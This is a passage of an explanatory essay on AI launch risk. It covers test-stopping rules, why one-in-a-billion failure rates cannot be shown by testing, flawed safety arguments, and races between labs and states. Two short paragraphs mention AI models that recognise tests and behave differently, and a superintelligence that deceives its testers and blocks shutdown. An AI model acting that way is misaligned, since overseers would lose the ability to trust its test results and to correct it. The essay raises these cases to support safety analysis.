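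| Twenty years to build, 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Tests lengthen the average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, they even raise the average risk at launch, but the launch comes two years earlier and the overall result is better. The wait also differs greatly between safe and dangerous systems. In the first scenario, the expected wait is 1.4 years if the risk started at 1 percent and 8.9 years if it started at 99 percent, whereas a fixed pause would be the same length for both.

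Bostrom attributes the small gains in utility partly to tests that are infrequent and not very sensitive. The first scenario allows only about four tests in the first six years. A system with a 1 percent risk passes 99 percent of the time and one with a 5 percent risk passes 95 percent of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the safer system by only 1.04. It would take 17 passes in a row to double those odds, whereas each observation in the earlier table multiplied the odds by 20. Bostrom notes that his tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at measuring moderate risks. These tests couldn't bring anyone close to certainty, and the model doesn't cover whether better tests would justify a longer wait.

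Tests could also be worth more than the model implies, because developers can learn from them what to repair. In the model, a failed test changes only people's beliefs about the system, not the pace of safety work.

### When to stop testing an AI model

Developers and governments already have to decide when to stop testing AI models. They often ask a model every question in a test the same number of times, even after further answers stop being informative. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program that decides during the test when to stop. The program comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI.

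The program estimates the model's success rate and calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a chosen probability, by default 97 percent. It stops once the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has set, or once further answers barely narrow it. The program does this for individual questions and for groups of questions, so testing can continue where results are still uncertain. The evaluator can look at the results after every answer without invalidating the estimate, because a Bayesian estimate depends only on the data and the initial assumptions, not on why testing stopped.

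Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (right or wrong, a grade on a scale, and a continuous measure) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, asked ten times each. Every test ran to the end, and the program recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, and 81 percent on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened results differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

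These savings are large and lose little accuracy, but all nine settings used the same basic design, and the savings would be smaller for shorter tests. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time.

The rule also differs from a value-of-information rule because it stops when the estimate is precise, regardless of what decision the estimate will inform. Suppose a developer will withhold a model if it succeeds at a dangerous task more than half the time. If the model has succeeded in 5 percent of attempts so far, the developer could stop testing long before knowing the rate to within a few points. But if the limit is 1 percent, an interval from 0 to 5 percent is too wide to show whether the model exceeds it.

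Pilditch includes a safeguard for this second kind of case, since a model that almost always fails may still have a dangerous ability. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. With the usual limit of five percentage points, the interval itself must be narrower than one point. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

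A simpler calculation than the program's shows roughly how much the safeguard helps. If every success rate is equally likely at the start and the model never succeeds, the 97 percent interval becomes narrower than five percentage points after 68 trials and narrower than one point after 348. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still have about a 70 percent chance of failing all 348. Another thousand trials would probably produce a success, but whether they are worth running depends on what the developer would do after seeing one.

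## Can a very small chance of error be known?

A few hundred trials can show that something happens less than once in a hundred attempts. Showing that a system's remaining chance of error is as low as one in a billion takes far stronger evidence. A group can test the system or argue from what it knows about how the system works, but both methods usually stop being informative long before the chance of error is that small.

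### How many tests it takes

If a system fails with probability p each time it runs, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the group needs enough consecutive passes that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. For small p, that takes about 3/p tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

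Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests, or 95 years at one test a second. Wald's method needs far fewer observations when each one clearly distinguishes a sound system from a faulty one, but here even a system that fails too often passes almost every test.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began to rely on software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years,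 and engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment Butler and Finelli use, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent with one bug removed to 0.08 percent with six removed. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

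*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by a different method. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It would need to have already run for a billion hours to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

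A good record with earlier products adds little confidence that the next one will work. If a way of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and we began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 percent, which is far too low for a launch. Someone could start with much more confidence, but then most of their final confidence would come from that starting assumption.

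Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes only about 1.3 years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

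Faster computers have made long simulated tests much easier to run. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people must then trust the simulation and the method that decides whether each answer is correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as one in 10,000, as some readers had assumed, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For a first launch, a simulation could provide billions of trials but might leave out the real-world feature that makes the system fail.

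### Checks that fail together

Combining several checks may be an easier way to reach a very small chance of error, but only if the checks rarely fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss one fault in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only one time in a million. But if 5 percent of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both, both miss about 51 faults in a million, 50 of them because of the shared cause. A third check with the same weakness would still miss those 50.

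Programmers have tried this with software by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000. They failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

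This can happen even if the teams never communicate and share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a tenth of those. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, but two versions fail together on 100 inputs in a million, whereas independence would imply one in a million.

Testing can reveal that checks fail together, but it can rarely rule this out. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions of a program fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two of them would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Even if the true rate were more than 300 times as high, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure.

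Tests of AI models may share a weakness of this kind. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers found that some models can tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of its tests and always behaves safely in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 30 of the passes are evidence of what it would do when it thinks its actions are real, and none would be if it recognised every test. Those 30 passes show that it fails less than about one time in ten, whereas 3,000 such passes would show that it fails less than about one time in a thousand.

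### When the safety argument may be wrong

Since testing can't establish such small probabilities, experts often calculate them from a theory of how the system works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The full probability is

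P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose an argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. It looks very solid, so we put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. If it is flawed, we think the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the argument's figure.

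More precise calculations within the argument would now barely lower the total risk. If they cut the experts' figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1 percent. Reducing the chance of a flaw in the argument by 1 percent would lower the total ten times as much as removing the one-in-a-billion risk entirely. With astronomical stakes, even a 0.1 percent reduction may be worth having, but the group should work on the possible flaw first.

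A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would need retracting if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although a mistake can kill. These comparisons are rough, since physicists assessing the risk of a global disaster should check their work far more carefully than a typical author does. But many flawed papers are never retracted.

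Careful arithmetic prevents only some of these flaws. The theory behind a calculation can be wrong, as it was when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactivity. A model can also leave something out even when the theory behind it is right.

To the objection that a flaw could equally mean the true risk is lower, Ord and colleagues reply that a risk of one in a billion can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. They acknowledge that their own reasoning could be mistaken too. But even with a 90 percent chance that the experts' figure should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

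A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance were also one in a billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would add only one in a trillion to the risk and would hardly matter. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a mistake in a safety report doesn't mean that disaster is likely.

The formula might also seem to forbid everything, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. That seems right for the pencil, but an act needs special scrutiny when someone can describe how it might cause a disaster, as physicists could for the atomic bomb.

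### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

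The famous number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. If Buck's account is accurate, it answers Rudner's question about how sure the scientists wanted to be. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths.

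But such a calculation may never have been done. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no probability in the technical report on ignition and no result from which to derive one. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the number, because Compton never corrected Buck in public. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large.

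Bethe's statements became firmer. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but he later called it "simply impossible" in his reply to a 1975 article that revived Compton's figure. In terms of the formula, "impossible" means that P(X | A) is zero, but the argument could still be wrong.

It is less clear how much doubt was reasonable before the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) note in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. The technical report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946 therefore assumed that the nuclei fuse very easily, and calculated that even then the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. Experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

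A margin of this kind is often more convincing than a tiny probability, because the conclusion holds despite some errors in the inputs. But it protects only against the errors it covers. The report left open a remote possibility that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way, and recommended further work.

Los Alamos physicists made a serious modelling error in another test, as Ord and colleagues recount. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected reactions involving lithium-7. Fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The designers knew the relevant theory and the high stakes, so neither kind of knowledge is enough to make a flaw improbable.

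### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. They had theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout space without visibly destroying moons or stars.

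One team used the cosmic-ray evidence to put the risk over the collider's planned ten years below two in 100 million. A second team used the Moon's survival to derive limits between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on its assumptions. In an early version of its paper, the second team described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. It withdrew such comments after Kent objected.

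Kent multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive. A two-in-100-million chance means 120 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance means 60,000. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so he thinks these limits alone could not show that it was safe. He stresses that the limits are upper bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may be zero.

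The limits from the Moon are also weaker than they look. They are set at the risk at which cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime, but the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving at that risk. As in the 3/p rule for tests, 95 percent confidence requires an expected number of three, which triples every limit.

Kent bases his acceptable limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which require people to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year. He suggests one in 10²² if future generations count too. The two-in-100-million limit, spread over ten years, is two million times higher than even the first of these.

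Kent concedes that this standard leaves out an experiment's benefits, which might justify a somewhat higher risk. He thinks asteroids might have about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction each year. He rejects the suggestion that a collider is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids, because one danger doesn't excuse adding another that people could easily avoid.

Probably no single argument could meet Kent's standard. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument behind the two-in-100-million limit. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

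The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any observers would find their own planet intact even if planets were often destroyed in this way. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion still held, as it often does when someone finds a flaw, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

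Black holes raised similar doubts. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined the physicist Frank Wilczek's assumptions about why the accelerators of the time could not produce them. By 2008 the question was whether the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva could make a black hole that would consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who examined the question, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the probability it gives.

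Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings is much better evidence than that number, because it doesn't depend on a single argument. It shows that several physical theories predict that small black holes would decay quickly. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

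Ord and colleagues praised this structure but considered the case unfinished. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the combined argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. Nobody had justified a higher one either, so the calculation is a clearer reason to keep working on the argument than to accept any particular estimate of the risk.

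### Getting below the floor

When possible flaws in the argument contribute most of the residual error, the group should look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose the second argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed one time in a million. If the chance of disaster is still one in a thousand when both are flawed, that possibility adds only one in a billion to the risk. If 5 percent of the flaws are shared, it adds about 51 in a billion, which is still far less than the one in a million from relying on the first argument alone.

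Ord and colleagues recommend having separate people repeat the calculations, using different theories to estimate the same risk, and appointing a team to argue that the act is dangerous. Repeating a calculation catches arithmetic errors but not a mistaken theory that everyone shares. The opposing team is useful only if its members can look for dangers that the original experts never considered.

The group can also look for a way to recover from failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that they don't need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection.

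A recovery plan that works nine times in ten would lower the residual error in the original example from one in a million to one in ten million. That is about 900 times the benefit of eliminating the one-in-a-billion risk in the experts' calculation. The plan can also work against a failure that nobody predicted, as long as people notice it in time and it doesn't disable the plan. A superintelligent system that deceived its testers might also be able to prevent them from shutting it down, so the tests and the recovery plan could fail together.

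If the group can find neither an independent argument nor a way to recover, more checks of the same kind may keep lowering its estimate of the error while the residual error hardly changes. In the model of waiting, r is then close to zero even though the group is still working. Since waiting longer only puts the prize at further risk, the group has to choose between launching with roughly its current error and giving up the launch.

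## What happens when rivals do not wait?

In the models of waiting, one group chooses its launch date alone. If a rival could launch first, the group faces an additional hazard while it refines, which can be far larger than the others. In the earlier example, a group with no rivals should wait 23 years, until its chance of error has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a rival launches first and takes the whole prize, the tolerated error rises to 50 percent. The group's error is already below that at the start, so it does best by launching at once. Even a 1 percent yearly chance of losing to a rival would cut the wait from 23 years to about a month.

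Most of this extra hazard falls only on the group, because if the rival is just as careful, humanity reaches the same future whoever launches first. But the rival can make the same calculation, and then whoever launches first does so with a 10 percent chance of error. If the two are evenly matched, neither has improved its chance of winning, and everyone faces ten times the risk.

Each group also bears only part of the risk it creates by rushing. Suppose launching a year earlier would gain a company $20 billion but add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is $10 billion, so launching early looks profitable to a company that doesn't count the 80 million expected deaths.

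### One mistaken judgment is enough

Several groups can make a premature launch likely even if none cares about winning. Suppose five groups each want to launch only when doing so would be good for everyone, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is ready. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches too early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With twenty groups, it is 88 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

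In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so temperatures fall for everyone. The country with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of many honest estimates is usually too high. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

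Independent checks reduced the risk of a premature launch when one group had to pass all of them first. Here independence raises that risk, because a single group's wrong approval is enough to cause a launch. If all five groups relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the risk would stay at 10 percent.

Requiring all five to approve would cut that chance to one in 100,000, but then any one of them could block a good launch. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of a wrongful veto would again be 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues see this as the same problem in reverse and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote among the five would keep the chance of either mistake below 1 percent.

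They recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. The groups could share their evidence or defer to one another. A group can also correct for the curse without contacting the others, by supposing that it is the only one in favour of launching and asking what it should then believe. The others' reluctance would be evidence that it has made a mistake.

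In their model, an act's true value and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four should each act only on one above 1. In the launch example, five groups that want to keep their joint chance of a mistake at 10 percent must each reduce their own to about 2 percent. Groups therefore have reason to use a stricter stopping rule when others could also act, although competition pushes them towards a looser one.

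*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, notes that even the principle's proponents concede that history doesn't clearly support it. That is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but past cases tell us little about acts that could kill everyone, because we could not be here to observe a past in which one had. The Earth's survival was weak evidence about colliders for the same reason.

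### Cutting precautions to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that do want to win. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

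A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Its utility if a rival succeeds depends on the enmity between the teams, and at the model's highest level of enmity it is also 0.

Suppose enmity is at this maximum and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and each extra win is worth s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds x to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/n, so adding teams lowers safety. If μ is at least n, the teams take full precautions.

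The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing every team's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because the leading team can see how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. The second team could catch up by dropping all its precautions, so the leader's safety, measured as its chance of avoiding disaster, can't exceed its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity between the teams is half as strong, the chance of disaster for five fully informed teams falls from 67 to 45 percent.

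Armstrong and colleagues also find exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If skill matters enough, adding teams makes this kind of race safer, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. With half the maximum enmity and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, if enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

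### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. If either firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

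Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 8 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 4 percent. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the hazard beyond the safe level is constant. If both firms slow down to match safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each gives up 2 percentage points of annual profit growth. If the hazard is below 2 percent a year, it is too small to justify that loss, and the firms race.

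A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 4 percent a year of growth. If the hazard is above 4 percent, slowing down is worthwhile even when the rival races, so pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. If the hazard is between 2 and 4 percent, either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Firms may accept a hazard that is terrible for everyone else. In this example, the firms race when the hazard is 1.5 percent a year, which adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster over 20 years. They race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society.

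Even when the hazard is high, a leader may prefer to race forever if capabilities are already far beyond the safe level when the firms begin, because safety research would take so long to catch up. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms develop new systems in secret and reveal them only at deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, with a discount rate of 12 percent, firms facing a 3 percent hazard can sustain pacing only if the lag is less than about 6.6 years. If the hazard is 2.2 percent, the limit is about one year. Above 4 percent, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, but a race is also possible.

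### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

The two models lead to opposite advice about transparency because rivals use information differently in each. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns how close its rivals are and then decides how many precautions to drop. Each team chooses only once, so nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because its rival would see it speed up and start racing too, and secrecy weakens that threat.

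Transparency is therefore more likely to help when rivals have agreed to limit their pace, or can reasonably expect one another to, because each needs to know whether the others are doing so. Without such restraint, learning that a rival is close behind may only make the leader less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could track its internal research. If the evaluator reported only whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace, rivals might be able to detect a breach without learning exactly how far ahead or behind they were. This wouldn't work if the agreed pace depended on each company's capability.

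### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI labs. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

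| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that is best for them together. It would allow another month of delay if that cut the total hazard over the whole period by 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 percent, 33 times as much, to accept the same delay. Discounting the future accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, ignoring the danger to the other two labs adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5.

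The contest is only part of the explanation, because it multiplies the effect of a second distortion, labs' failure to take full account of the danger they create. If labs still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if that comes first, but only 39 percent if labs already take full account of the danger.

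Gan describes these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so it isn't evidence that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain.

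As in the simpler model of waiting, delay helps only if safety research keeps making progress. Without that progress, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The tiny research share under the common rule also depends on computing power doubling every six months, which would give each lab almost 3,000 times as much by the end of the 69 months as at the start.

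One lab can't achieve much by adopting the common rule alone. The other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan finds that open publication could replace the rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

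Even under the common rule, the labs act well before they are nearly certain of safety. They accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe because the rule discounts the future by 3 percent a year and includes only their own losses. Coordination removes the pressure from rivals, but the labs still have to decide how long to wait, just as a single group does.

### How people behave in a simple race

These models assume that competitors calculate their best strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent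 chance of being the last.

Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Only players who chose the unsafe option in every round faced the maximum chance, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a player who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

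In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were almost twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. It also didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

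The response to a rival's choice is the stronger of these findings, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each firm's restraint depends on the other's. But both findings need to be tested again, because they came from a search through the data after the planned tests had failed. The game also leaves out the shared danger, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a failed launch could also kill those who had been careful.

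### When states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes an argument that critics of a ban on superintelligence often make, that no country would keep to it because each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. The paper models two states that care only about their own interests. Each can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to take full precautions. Pausing slows a state down, but it may still win.

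As a simplified illustration of the argument, suppose two states are equally capable. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer wins 80 percent of the time.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it gets 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.5. If the other state is racing, joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C, so pausing is better only when C is above 7.5. Both states will therefore race if C is below 1.5 and pause if it is above 7.5. Between those values, each does best by doing what the other does, so they can pause together only if they trust each other enough.

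Roussel and colleagues find these three outcomes and a fourth that arises when one state is ahead. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help sustain it.

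The argument shows that self-interest doesn't always favour a race, but it is less clear that governments are near the point where they would pause. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but think the room is growing as concern about AI rises. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Most of their evidence of rising concern comes from open letters and opinion polls, and governments may not weigh a catastrophe in the same way as people who sign letters.

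### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs described their companies' position in similar terms in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reproduced in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

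The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement had more than 1,200 signatories by 29 July. Clark lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among them.

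In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. If they all meant it, each would probably slow down if the others did. But public support is easy to give and doesn't show what a company would do if it could gain a lead in secret.

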